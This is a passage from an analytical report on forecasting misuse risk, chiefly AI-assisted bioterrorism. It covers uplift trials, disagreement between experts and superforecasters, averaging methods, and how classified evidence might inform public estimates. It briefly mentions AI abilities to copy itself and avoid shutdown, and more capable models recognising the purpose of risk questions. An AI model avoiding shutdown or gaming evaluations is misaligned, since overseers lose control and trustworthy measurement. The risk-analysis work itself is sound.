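Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The study supports a narrower conclusion, because it had no group without AI and so could not measure uplift. The median is also the wrong measure when the danger comes from a few unusual people. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85 percent of that group's total. In Righetti's model, an increase from 0.1 to 1 percent in the share of people without scientific training who can make a virus is already serious. A study of 20 people can't distinguish those two rates. The score of 56 was also for a plan,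 and it doesn't show that the plan's author could have carried it out.

AI may have helped novices so much less than its test scores suggested for several reasons. Experts write the questions on such tests in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. In Active Site's trial, the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences. Forty percent of the people with AI never uploaded a picture, even though the models could examine one, and participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. People who used AI more were not noticeably more successful at growing cells, which counts against the simplest explanation, that people didn't use it enough.

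The trial could also understate the danger. In his METR post, Righetti, a senior author of both the trial and the lone-wolf model, points out that people may take a long time to learn to use AI well, and that other companies may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. A determined attacker could practise for longer than eight weeks. On the other hand, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not need to hide their work, and an attacker would find both conditions much harder to arrange.

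Trials are also slow. Four new leading models came out while Active Site's trial was running, and the models it tested were outdated by the time the results appeared in February 2026. METR puts the cost at $1.9 million and suggests running such trials about twice a year. Until someone runs them that often, forecasters will have many new test scores but hardly any new measurements of what people can do with the models.

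### Two errors that partly cancel

The panels underestimated how soon models would get high test scores and too readily assumed that capable models would help beginners. Estimates of misuse rely on both judgments, so the first error lowers them and the second raises them.

The forecaster in the earlier example gave AI a 10 percent chance of passing the virology test and put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.3 percent overall, or 1.5 percent if AI passed. AI then passed. If she corrects only her forecast of AI progress, her estimate rises to 1.5 percent. But if the trial also convinces her that a model with that score helps novices much less than she had assumed, she might lower her estimate to 0.4 percent. That would be close to her original 0.3 percent, even though both of the judgments behind it had changed.

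This probably doesn't explain why the later panel's median was still 0.3 percent after o3 had passed. Those forecasters had not yet seen the trial results, and most of them expected AI to help the novices. A nearly unchanged estimate can therefore be reasonable even if the forecasters didn't have good reasons for it.

The errors also might not cancel out for every kind of attacker. Trained biologists can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, so AI might help them more than it helped the students in the trial. Active Site tested only novices, so its results do not show whether the forecasters also overestimated AI's help to experts.

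### Biological attacks from 2013 to 2022

Neither the virology test nor the laboratory trial measured how many people want to carry out an attack, but an older exercise comes closer. In a 2014 report, the terrorism researcher Gary Ackerman described how futurists and biosecurity specialists had given low, middle and high estimates of the probability that various groups would carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. Clancy added up the groups' probabilities to get the expected number of attacks and compared it with the actual number, which was "apparently 1".

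| Specialists' estimates | Attacks expected in ten years | Chance of one attack or none if the estimate was right |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.23 | 65% |
| Middle | 2.75 | 24% |
| High | 5.4 | 3% |

If attacks happen independently of each other, as the last column assumes, the high estimates look wrong. The low estimates fit best, but a single attack is only about twice as likely under them as under the middle ones, so the decade's record gives little reason to choose between the two. Clancy treats the comparison as weak evidence for preferring superforecasters, who usually give lower estimates of catastrophic risk, but says it "isn't a lot to go on". No superforecasters answered Ackerman's questions, so the exercise can't show that they would have done better.

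The count of one also depends on the definition of a biological attack. Databases differ on whether to count ricin as a biological weapon. If the three unrelated cases of ricin letters in the spring of 2013 all counted, the middle estimates would be more accurate than the low ones.

Adding up the estimates also discards the information that would best test knowledge of attackers. The specialists gave a separate probability for each kind of group, and the total can be right even if they were wrong about which groups would attack. Suppose a panel gives a religious movement a 90 percent chance of an attack and lone individuals 10 percent. If a lone individual then carries out the only attack of the decade, the panel's expected total of one attack is correct, even though it misjudged who was dangerous. A former intelligence official should have the greatest advantage in judging which groups are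 dangerous, because agencies collect information about the aims of particular groups.

Scoring the estimates group by group would be more informative than comparing totals, but with one attack it would mostly show whether the panel had been lucky with a single group. A record of which groups had seriously tried to obtain a biological weapon, whether or not they succeeded, would be more useful. Some of those attempts may appear only in classified files, so the people best able to score the forecasts may be unable to publish the results.

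## How should disagreement within and between panels be read?

When one forecaster puts the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.005 percent and another at 1 percent, nobody can yet check who is right, so it is more practical to ask why they disagree. Forecasters with the same public evidence often differ by a factor of ten or a hundred, even after weeks of discussion. So if a former official's estimate is ten times as high as everyone else's, the gap is only weak evidence that the estimate reflects secret information.

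### Five reasons for different answers

Two people may give different probabilities because they know different facts, including secret information that only one of them has. They may also agree on the facts but disagree about what causes what, such as whether easier laboratory work would tempt more people to attack. They may have understood the question differently, or have different habits with small probabilities, so that one writes 1 percent and the other 0.01 percent when both mean "very unlikely".

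| Reason for the gap | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Different facts | The gap shrinks when both people read the same evidence |
| Different models of the world | The gap survives shared evidence, and the two expect different consequences from the same event |
| Different readings of the question | Their written reasons describe different events, or the gap shrinks when the organiser rewords the question |
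| Different habits with small probabilities | One person is also higher on unrelated rare events, or the answers change with the format |
| Secret information | The gap is large on questions that classified files could answer and small on the others |

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD about arguments over AI on a podcast, sorts people's premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. The first three roughly match the readings, facts and models in the table. Moral premises shouldn't affect a probability, although two people who both put a risk at 1 percent may disagree about whether that risk is acceptable. The paper doesn't list secret evidence or people's habits with numbers, but both matter more in a survey of probabilities than in a podcast.

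### The hundredfold gap over engineered pathogens

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced a very large gap between superforecasters and specialists in biological risk. The table gives each group's median probability that an engineered pathogen would do this much harm by 2100, as reported by Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

| Harm from an engineered pathogen | Superforecasters | Biorisk specialists | Ratio |
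|---|---|---|---|
| Kills more than 1% of humanity within five years | 4% | 10.25% | 2.6 |
| Kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 0.8% | 3% | 3.8 |
| Leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |

The groups disagreed much more about extinction than about smaller disasters. The superforecasters' medians imply that about one in 80 catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity would go on to kill almost everyone, compared with one in three for the specialists. Ratios of medians are only a rough guide to what any one person thought. Most of the hundredfold gap therefore comes from disagreement over whether an epidemic could kill nearly everybody, rather than whether somebody would start one. The groups were much closer on disasters that kill thousands or millions, which are the usual subject of misuse estimates.

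The specialists' 1 percent also comes from very few people. Fourteen biorisk specialists answered the survey before the tournament, and seven answered the later survey, which produced these extinction figures. Eight of the fourteen were graduate students. The organisers recruited partly from people who study threats to humanity's existence, so Williams warns against treating the specialists as representative of their field.

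The superforecasters' median for extinction fell about tenfold between the two surveys, while the specialists' rose slightly. The two groups never debated this question, because the organisers had kept it out of the main tournament in case the discussion produced dangerous ideas. These changes therefore don't show that debate failed to bring the groups together. Participants did discuss whether a pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity, and the specialists still ended up at more than twice the superforecasters' figure.

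Forecasters disagreed in part about whether a base rate for biological attacks should include attempts and suspected attacks or only confirmed, successful ones. Most counted only events that would have met the question's threshold, which usually gave a base rate of zero. Classified files on foiled plots would make little difference to their estimates, but could greatly change those of forecasters who include attempts.

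The specialists' answers were also hard to reconcile with each other. They expected non-state groups to carry out two attacks by 2050 that would each kill at least 1,000 people, while the superforecasters expected one. But for attacks that kill at least 100,000, the specialists' median was zero and the superforecasters' was 0.038. Williams suggests that people may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular causes, or that the specialists had other causes in mind, such as an AI system that releases a pathogen by itself. Some may also have written zero when they thought the expected number was small but not zero.

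### Answers in two clusters

Righetti found two clusters, one high and one low, in survey answers on whether anyone already knows of a virus design that could start an epidemic. Both clusters appeared among specialists and among superforecasters, so comparing the two groups' medians would not have shown the main disagreement.

Misreading the question may explain part of the split. Some people who answered above 95 percent cited past pandemic strains such as COVID-19 as proof, although such a strain would not necessarily cause a new pandemic today. Many seemed unsure whether to allow for public health measures, though they were meant to. But the specialists Righetti interviewed were also divided, so clearer wording would probably not have removed the split entirely. He gave the survey answers little weight because they were so divided.

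The split matters because of how Righetti calculates the chance that a release becomes an epidemic. He multiplies a 40 percent chance that a suitable design is already known by a 50 percent chance that the attacker identifies it and an 80 percent chance that it then spreads. The result is 16 percent, which he rounds to 20. Replacing the 40 percent with 5 or 95 percent gives 2 or 38 percent. At his baseline of about 0.008 capable attempts a year, the yearly risk of an epidemic would then be about 0.02 or 0.3 percent.

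A median can be misleading when answers form clusters. If 11 people answer 5 percent and 10 answer 95 percent, the median is 5 percent, but it jumps to 95 percent if one person switches from the low answer to the high one. The mean is about 48 percent, which nobody on the panel believes. The mean is still a reasonable number for someone who has to make a decision and can't tell which cluster is right. Publishing all the answers would let readers see the clusters.

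Organisers can catch some misreadings before they publish. Righetti alerted any of his eleven reviewers whose answers contained clear errors or inconsistencies, and let them revise. This is sensible and takes little effort, but an organiser who queries every strange answer may talk someone out of an estimate based on evidence they can't mention.

Experts on a panel can disagree about what a question means even when it is carefully written. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025) describes three workshops that the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, held in 2024 on how a crisis might lead to nuclear war. Participants were asked for probabilities over the duration of the crisis, with no fixed time limit. Nuclear experts generally expected a conflict to develop quickly, and some said a one-year limit would have changed their answers little. Forecasters mostly expected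 a slower conflict and said such a limit would have lowered their probabilities.

### Habits with very small numbers

People who gave higher estimates of AI risk in the 2022 tournament also tended to give higher estimates for biological risks and nuclear weapons, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Knowledge of viruses could explain an unusual answer about engineered pathogens, but not one about nuclear war. The correlation suggests that a person's general outlook, or habits with numbers, affects all their answers.

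The gap between specialists and superforecasters also appears in estimates of nuclear risk. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The experts' median was 5 percent and the superforecasters' was 1 percent. Some of the gap over engineered pathogens may therefore have causes unrelated to biology.

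The format of a question can have an even larger effect. When the organisers of the 2022 tournament asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5 percent. They later gave people from the same sample examples of unlikely events and asked for odds instead. The median was about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower. Experienced forecasters are probably less affected by the format, but a panel that answers in percentages still shouldn't be compared with one that answers in odds.

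Some people also answer zero. They probably mean that the risk is too small to be worth estimating, although a probability of zero, taken literally, means that no evidence could change their minds. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that superforecasters gave at least two thirds of the zeros in four sets of extinction forecasts from the tournament.

An organiser can check for such habits by adding questions about rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning. If a former official's estimates for those are ten times too high, a tenfold gap on biological attacks probably isn't due to secret evidence.

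### Does discussion close the gap?

If people disagree because they know different facts, sharing those facts should bring their views closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes a project that tested this with people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100. That question covers much more than misuse.

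Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were specialists concerned about AI. They spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking to each other. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Even this small convergence was partly due to outside events. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the attention AI risk had started to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

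Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap. Near-term facts don't explain much of it either. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

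The two sides differed mainly in their models of the world. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically useful mental work. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others. The groups gave fairly similar chances, 30 and 40 percent, of a broader set of terrible outcomes from AI over the next thousand years.

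The larger 2022 tournament had a similar result. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither specialists nor superforecasters materially changed the other group's views in four months, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe when events are unlikely to embarrass them soon. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future.

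Opponents sometimes change their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with someone they disagreed with. About 34 percent said that beliefs had changed, 24 percent said they hadn't, and 41 percent gave more complicated answers. Scholars can often run a study together to see whose prediction was right, but people who disagree about the risk of an epidemic in 2028 can test only parts of the question this way, such as laboratory skill.

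The Carnegie workshops are closer to a panel on AI misuse, because the 36 participants included forecasters, nuclear experts and several former senior government or military officials. They estimated how likely a crisis was to escalate through five levels, from 100 additional deaths to a nuclear attack on an American state. They discussed how each step might happen but were not allowed to reveal their estimates until everyone had submitted them.

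The submitted estimates varied enormously. For one scenario involving China, the highest probability of a nuclear attack on an American state was about 10^20 times the lowest. If the crisis happened once a second, one participant would expect such an attack after about 11 seconds, and another would expect to wait more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

Multiplication explains some of the disagreement. A person who gives each of five steps a 10 percent chance gets an overall chance of 1 in 100,000, while someone who gives each step 1 percent gets 1 in 10 billion. Righetti's model also multiplies five factors to get the yearly risk of an epidemic. If one person's estimate for every factor were three times another's, their results would differ 243-fold. Some of the Carnegie participants also struggled with conditional probabilities, even after practice.

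Kwong and colleagues found no relationship between people's expertise and their estimates of escalation, but the answers varied so widely that a moderate one would have been hard to detect. They also found disagreements that a single probability would have hidden. On average, a participant's numbers implied a 70 to 75 percent chance that an all-out war would take the path that person thought most likely, but in each scenario participants chose between five and eight different paths as the most likely. Similarly, two former officials who both answer 1 percent may have different attackers in mind.

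The organisers kept the numbers secret to stop people from copying each other. Participants who see the group's answers may move toward them because of social pressure or lack of confidence, as may have happened after Active Site's laboratory trial. The panel then looks more certain than it is. Asking people privately what changed their minds would help to separate persuasion from conformity.

### Turning different answers into one number

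Suppose three forecasters put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.005, 0.3 and 1 percent. These were the lower quartile, median and upper quartile in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey before the laboratory trial. An organiser could combine them by taking the median, the arithmetic mean or the geometric mean (the cube root of their product).

| | Median | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
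|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 0.3% | 0.435% | 0.11% |
| If the highest answer were 10% | 0.3% | 3.4% | 0.25% |
| If the lowest answer were 0.00005% | 0.3% | 0.433% | 0.025% |

The arithmetic mean suits decisions about how much to spend. If each forecaster is equally likely to be right, the chance of an epidemic is the average of their three probabilities. But the mean depends mostly on the highest answer, which may be a mistake.

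The choice of averaging method can determine whether a safeguard seems worth buying. Righetti values a life at about $8.75 million, following US government practice, so an epidemic that killed 100,000 people would cost $875 billion in lives alone. Preventing all such epidemics would be worth $3.8 billion a year using the arithmetic mean, $2.6 billion using the median and $1 billion using the geometric mean. A safeguard that did this for $2 billion a year would look worthwhile under the first two methods but not under the third.

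The median suits a public summary of what a typical panel member thinks, especially if some members may have misread the question. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that taking medians in the 2022 tournament improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual forecasters. But the table shows that the median doesn't change when the highest answer rises.

The geometric mean makes sense if the forecasters have much the same evidence and each estimate is off from the true risk by a random factor. It suits an agency that sorts threats into bands, each ten times as likely as the one below, or wants to track proportional changes in a panel's opinion. An agency shouldn't use it to set a budget when one forecaster may be right and the others wrong, because it gives too little weight to the possibility that the risk is high. A single answer of zero also makes the mean zero,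 so *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* excluded zeros from its calculations.

Sometimes the choice of method or panel makes no difference to the decision. Clancy used forecasts from the 2022 tournament to ask whether faster scientific progress is worth the risk of more engineered pandemics. He estimates that the specialists' forecasts imply 20 times as much extra yearly mortality as the superforecasters', but both are low enough for the benefits of science to outweigh the deaths. When he includes extinction, the specialists' forecasts are 140 times as high as the superforecasters', and the answer can depend on which group he believes and how much he values the distant future.

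People can also agree on what a policy would do while disagreeing about the level of risk. Williams and colleagues asked about six policies for preventing nuclear war. The median expert thought the six together would cut the risk by half, and the median superforecaster thought they would cut it by 42 percent. But halving a 5 percent risk removes 2.5 percentage points, while cutting a 1 percent risk by 42 percent removes 0.42, so the groups might still disagree about how much to spend on the policies.

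### A former official who says 3 percent

Suppose most of a panel puts the yearly risk of an epidemic attack at 0.3 percent and a former intelligence official puts it at 3 percent. Because she gave a number, readers can see that her estimate is ten times higher. A verbal estimate would have been harder to compare. Williams and colleagues cite a survey in which readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20 to 80 percent.

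If she would have agreed with the others before seeing any secret evidence, we can calculate how strong that evidence must have been. A probability of 0.3 percent is odds of about 1 to 332, and 3 percent is odds of about 1 to 32. The evidence must have multiplied her odds by about ten, meaning it was about ten times as likely to appear when an attack was coming as when none was.

An ordinary report probably isn't that strong. Suppose she read that a violent group was trying to recruit a virologist, and that the intelligence services would receive such a report in 90 percent of years with an attack and 20 percent of years without one. The report is then 4.5 times as likely if an attack is coming, which raises the risk from 0.3 to about 1.3 percent. It would justify an estimate of 3 percent only if the services received such reports in fewer than 9 percent of the years without an attack.

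The reliability of the source also limits how strong a report can be as evidence. If there was a 10 percent chance that an informant would invent the story when no attack was coming, the report can't be more than ten times as likely if one was coming, however alarming its contents.

Much intelligence concerns general conditions rather than a particular attack, and such intelligence has to be even stronger to justify a higher estimate. Suppose the yearly risk is either 0.2 percent or, in a much more dangerous world, 10 percent. Someone who answers 0.3 percent gives the dangerous world about a 1 percent chance, and someone who answers 3 percent gives it about 29 percent. To justify moving from the first answer to the second, an official would need evidence almost forty times as likely in the dangerous world as in the safer one.

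A complete count of secret plots could change an estimate of the attempt rate. Suppose outsiders expect one serious attempt a decade, but the files record five in the last decade. Five attempts are about 12 times as likely if the true average is ten a decade as if it is one. Four would hardly favour either rate, while six would be more than 120 times as likely under the higher one. The specialists who thought intended ricin attacks were far more common than the public record suggests may have been thinking of a gap this large. But if the police stopped all five plots, the risk of an epidemic would rise by much less than the attempt rate.

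A tenfold increase is therefore plausible if the official knows of a specific, well-sourced plot by people who are still free, or of many plots that failed because of obstacles AI could remove. An official who left government years ago is unlikely to know of a current plot.

Suppose five former officials all answer 3 percent. A reader who treated their answers as five separate pieces of evidence, and multiplied the odds by ten for each, would raise the estimated risk from 0.3 to 99.7 percent. But if the officials all read the same report, the estimate should stay at 3 percent. Once the reader has allowed for the report, the other four answers are equally likely whether or not an attack is coming. They show only that several people found the report convincing. Two independent reports of this strength would justify an estimate of about 23 percent, so the estimate depends heavily on whether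 the officials had one source or two.

### Whether to defer to evidence that nobody else can see

The main argument for deferring to the official is that she may know everything the other forecasters know, and more. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann that supports this. Perfectly rational people who start from the same probabilities can't continue to disagree if their rationality and current probabilities are common knowledge among them. They don't need to exchange evidence, because each person's number already reflects it. If the official is sensible, the others should take her 3 percent estimate seriously without hearing her reasons. The law may prevent her from explaining, so her silence doesn't show that her reasons are bad. Ignoring a correct warning could also do far more harm than adding an unnecessary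 safeguard.

Political leaders sometimes act on such estimates. Kwong and colleagues cite the journalist Bob Woodward's account of autumn 2022, when US intelligence agencies reportedly saw a 50 percent chance that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine surrounded its troops in Kherson. This fear apparently led to a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow. But readers of a survey can't ask for the evidence behind an estimate the way a president can.

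The argument against deferring is that the theorem's conditions rarely hold. The same paper notes that the assumption of identical starting points is doubtful, and that people may struggle to make their honest estimates known to everyone. In the adversarial collaboration on AI, participants had eight weeks to share their evidence, and the two sides still differed by a factor of more than 160. A tenfold gap could easily come from different starting points alone. In the survey before the laboratory trial, a quarter of the forecasters answered 1 percent or more, so a high estimate is not unusual enough to suggest secret knowledge.

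The official may also be unaware of public evidence, such as the results of a recent laboratory trial. Travers and colleagues found that people tend to infer quality from secrecy, so a reader's feeling that the official must know something is not a reliable guide.

A reader can combine the estimates of 0.3 and 3 percent. If there is a 25 percent chance that strong secret evidence explains the gap, and the panel's figure is otherwise right, the combined estimate is 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 0.3, or about 1 percent. The 25 percent is a judgment, and it should depend on the question. It should be much higher for the number of plots the police stopped while she was in office, and close to zero for whether a novice can grow a virus with a chatbot's help.

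## How could a panel be connected to classified knowledge without disclosing it?

The reader in the last example had to guess how likely it was that secret evidence explained a former official's estimate. Someone inside government could check the files, but it is harder to use what they find to improve a public estimate without publishing the files' contents.

### Publishing only the gap between two panels

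An agency could put the same questions to a panel of people who have read the relevant classified files and a panel of outsiders, then publish only the gap between the two panels' median answers. Outsiders would have more confidence in public estimates where the gap was small and would know to distrust those where it was large.

The closest precedent is the intelligence agencies' prediction market, which shared 139 questions with the Good Judgment Project. But Goldstein and colleagues published how much the two differed in accuracy after the events, not how much their forecasts differed beforehand.

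Publishing the gap hides the insiders' answer only if the outsiders' answer is secret too. If the outsiders' median is 0.3 percent and the insiders' is reported to be five times as high, anyone can work out that the insiders said 1.5 percent. The agency could instead publish one of three phrases, such as "about the same", "more than three times higher" and "more than three times lower".

Even a phrase can reveal a lot. The earlier reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the security services secretly stopped several plots last year. Suppose the chance that the agency will publish "more than three times higher" is 70 percent if they did and 10 percent if they didn't. On seeing that phrase, the reader should raise the estimate from 10 percent to 0.07 ÷ (0.07 + 0.09), or 44 percent. The agency would also have to promise in advance to publish the result whatever it was, because otherwise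 its silence would be a hint.

Publishing one average gap across forty questions would be safer. Readers would learn roughly how far to adjust public estimates in general, but very little about the attempt rate.

The gap might also come from differences between the people rather than the files. An agency could avoid this problem by recruiting only people with clearances, choosing half of them at random to read the files, and comparing the two halves.

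### A secret report with a public version

A panel whose members all have security clearances can hear classified briefings, write a restricted report and release whatever the government allows. The National Academies, private institutions that advise the US government on science, have done this for nuclear dangers.

In 2019, Congress ordered a study of how the government assesses the risks of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism. The first phase used only unclassified information. Its report, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), concluded that expert judgment is often the only information available about parts of the risk. For the second phase, a committee held classified meetings over seven months. Its full report contained Controlled Unclassified Information, which is unclassified but restricted by the government. The Academies published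 a short version in 2023 and a longer one in 2024, the latter under the same title as the first-phase report.

The committee found few attempts anywhere in government to assess the overall risk of nuclear war or nuclear terrorism. Most agencies were answering narrower questions, such as how to set a budget. Intelligence agencies study what adversaries want and can do, but they don't usually assess how vulnerable the United States is or how bad the consequences would be. A cleared panel on AI misuse might likewise find that nobody in government has calculated the overall risk.

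The two public versions also show that restricted material isn't always about sources or plots. The 2024 version includes a conclusion that officials often rely on "intelligence-informed leadership judgment", meaning that they read intelligence reports and draw their own conclusions. The committee warned that this limits officials' options because the reports leave so much out. The National Academies had left this conclusion out of the 2023 summary, so its readers had no way to know that a criticism of how officials make decisions was missing.

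A separate committee spent 18 months producing the National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024). It put its 38 findings in a public report and some of the supporting data in a classified annex. The committee wrote publicly that it did not expect terrorists to set off a nuclear bomb soon, either state-built or improvised. That judgment is useful and comes from people who saw classified evidence, but an estimator can't do much with it because it would fit a yearly risk of 0.01 percent or 1 percent.

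This design is also slow. Congress ordered the study of risk methods in 2019, and the longer public version appeared in 2024. By the time an AI panel on that timetable published its report, hardly anyone would still be using the models it described.

One of the committee's proposals would suit AI better. US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces, keeps a daily assessment of the risk that deterrence will fail. The committee suggested letting outside experts review the assessment's general scope and method while its sources stay classified. An agency that estimates AI misuse could similarly publish its list of factors and its definition of an attempt while keeping the numbers secret.

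### One official number in a public model

Officials could also do the reverse and supply a number for a model that is otherwise public. Researchers would define the attempt rate exactly, as Righetti did. Serving officials would then each give a low and high value, and their agency would approve a combined range for release. The officials' knowledge would be current, and nobody would have to submit an article for prepublication review.

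The attempt rate is a sensible choice because it depends on intentions, which intelligence agencies study. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the head of the government's National Counterproliferation Center testified in 2006 that the key questions for intelligence concerned what actual adversaries wanted and could do, and were "primarily not highly technical".

Even a fairly wide official range would help. Righetti's range for trained biologists runs from 0.03 to 3 attempts per million people a year. With his best guesses for the other factors, the yearly probability that biologists would cause an epidemic is between 0.012 and 1.2 percent. If officials said the rate was between 0.1 and 1, that probability would narrow to between 0.04 and 0.4 percent. The public would learn that a yearly probability above 0.4 percent was unlikely, but not how many plots the officials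 knew about.

Officials who thought even this was too revealing could release a ratio, for example that biologists are about ten times as likely as other graduates to attempt an attack. As shown earlier, AI might raise the risk twofold or twentyfold, depending on which group has more undetected plotters. A ratio would help settle that without disclosing either group's rate.

### The bioterrorism assessment of 2006

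The US government has already put intelligence analysts' probabilities into a model of biological attacks, although the model was secret too. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006, covering 28 biological agents, to help the government decide which ones to prepare for.

The assessment used an event tree, which divides an attack into steps such as choosing a target, choosing a pathogen and obtaining it. Experts gave a probability for each step, and other models estimated the casualties. DHS then divided each agent's risk by the total for all agents, so the results showed each agent's share of the risk but not how large the total was.

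DHS asked the National Academies to review its bioterrorism risk assessment. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) reported mathematical and statistical mistakes, needlessly complicated models and basic problems with how the assessment represented terrorists. Five committee members summarised the criticisms in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They objected most that the assessment treated terrorists' decisions like earthquakes or equipment failures, even though terrorists look for weaknesses and adapt.

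Suppose analysts think that 80 percent of attackers would use agent A and 20 percent agent B, and that each attack would kill 1,000 people. A perfect vaccine against A would prevent 80 percent of the deaths if attackers' choices stayed the same, but none if everyone who would have used A switched to B. Treating today's probabilities as fixed can therefore give the wrong answer about a safeguard, even if they are accurate. The same could happen if a company made its AI model refuse dangerous questions and attackers switched to a model they could download.

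Parnell and colleagues also argued that multiplying many small probabilities makes a threat look insignificant, and gave the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example. This argument is weaker, because a model that adds up the probabilities of all the possible plots can still give a high total even though each detailed plot is improbable.

In its reply to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) said the intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims and reasoning when they chose their probabilities. It also objected that the committee's alternatives assumed terrorists would know which attack would kill the most people, when even the US government couldn't always predict that. Both points are reasonable, but neither addresses the vaccine problem, because the analysts' probabilities described terrorists' choices before any new defence.

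DHS defended the relative results by saying that the White House wanted to compare agents and that anyone with the model could restore the absolute numbers at the push of a button. Rankings are enough to divide a fixed budget between vaccines, but they can't show whether the budget should be ten times larger, which is closer to the question AI companies and governments face.

The two sides never agreed on the alleged mathematical mistakes. DHS accepted only one and maintained that it had no effect on the results. Outsiders couldn't settle the matter because DHS had classified the assessment as Secret and declassified only portions of it. After the review came out, DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations", which left DHS to decide which ones qualified.

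### Weighting members by their scores

The statistician Roger Cooke developed a way to give more weight to panel members who judge their own uncertainty well. Members first answer test questions to which the organiser has the answers. For each question, they give a low value that they think the truth has a 5 percent chance of falling below, a middle value, and a high value that they think it has a 95 percent chance of falling below. The organiser scores how well these ranges match the true answers and how narrow they are, then multiplies the two scores to get each member's weight.

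Suppose two people answer ten test questions. The truth should fall outside a good forecaster's ranges about once. One person gives narrow ranges and misses seven times, with four true values below the range and three above. The other gives wide ranges and misses once. Their accuracy scores are about 0.0001 and 0.7. Even if the first person's score for narrowness is three times as high, the second gets more than 99.9 percent of the weight. The method can therefore base a panel's estimate almost entirely on one or two people's answers.

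Bier's *Calibration of Expert Judgments in Counterterrorism Risk Assessment* describes a project that weighted specialists by their performance on test questions, to estimate quantities with too little historical data. The hard part is choosing the questions. If they are all about published science, a virologist may score well and a former official who knows about secret plots may score badly, so the weighting would remove the knowledge the organiser wanted. Skill on the test questions may also not carry over to rare events, as with the forecasters of Active Site's trial.

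An agency could write test questions with classified answers, such as how many plots of a certain kind it knew of in 2018. Former officials would answer in a secure room, and cleared staff would mark the answers and give the organiser only a weight for each official. A high weight would show that the official knew the answers, but not what they were. But it might only reflect a good memory for old cases, and outsiders would have to trust the marking.

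### Too few people, and language models in their place

All four designs depend on finding suitable people. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Participants thought that meaningful estimates required people who knew a field such as biology and enough about AI, and that such people were very rare. Requiring clearances as well would leave even fewer candidates.

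Generalist forecasters are easier to find. Some workshop participants thought generalists could match specialists on certain estimates, but others doubted that this applied to new and highly technical questions. The workshop left open whether a superforecaster can usefully judge how much an AI capability helps with a particular step of a cyberattack.

Another proposal is to use language models in place of the experts. They are cheap and always available, and Jackson and colleagues cite promising work in which their risk estimates closely tracked those of human experts. But other studies they review found that models were biased towards well-documented subjects and that different models gave different estimates. In cybersecurity, the models' estimates were coherent and plausible, but nobody had shown them to be accurate. Asking AI systems how dangerous AI systems are is also circular, especially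 if more capable ones recognise the purpose of the question. Policymakers may trust the models' answers less than a human panel's, even when the answers are just as good.

A language model trained on public text could help an agency measure how much its classified files matter, though it can't supply secret knowledge itself. The agency could run the same model on a secure network with and without the files and compare the answers. Because the model is the same each time, differences between people's careers and temperaments would not distort the comparison. The model might still misinterpret the files, for instance by treating ten reports from one source as ten sources.

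### Companies' reports of misuse

AI companies hold evidence about attempted misuse that is neither public nor classified, because they can see what people ask their models. Some publish reports on users they have caught. Anthropic, for example, has disclosed five cases of misuse in biology. Workshop participants recommended checking usage logs and reports on known attackers to see whether a risk model's assumptions still hold, including assumptions about how often people try a given attack.

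Panels can use developers' published reports of misuse without anyone's permission, and the evidence is recent. But a company sees only its own users, and someone who downloads a model and runs it at home leaves no record with the developer. A legitimate researcher can also look much like someone planning harm. Participants worried that developers would publicise their successes and omit their failures. A rise from five cases to fifty might mean more attempts, more customers or better detection, so a panel should ask for the number of users and any changes in monitoring along with the number of cases.

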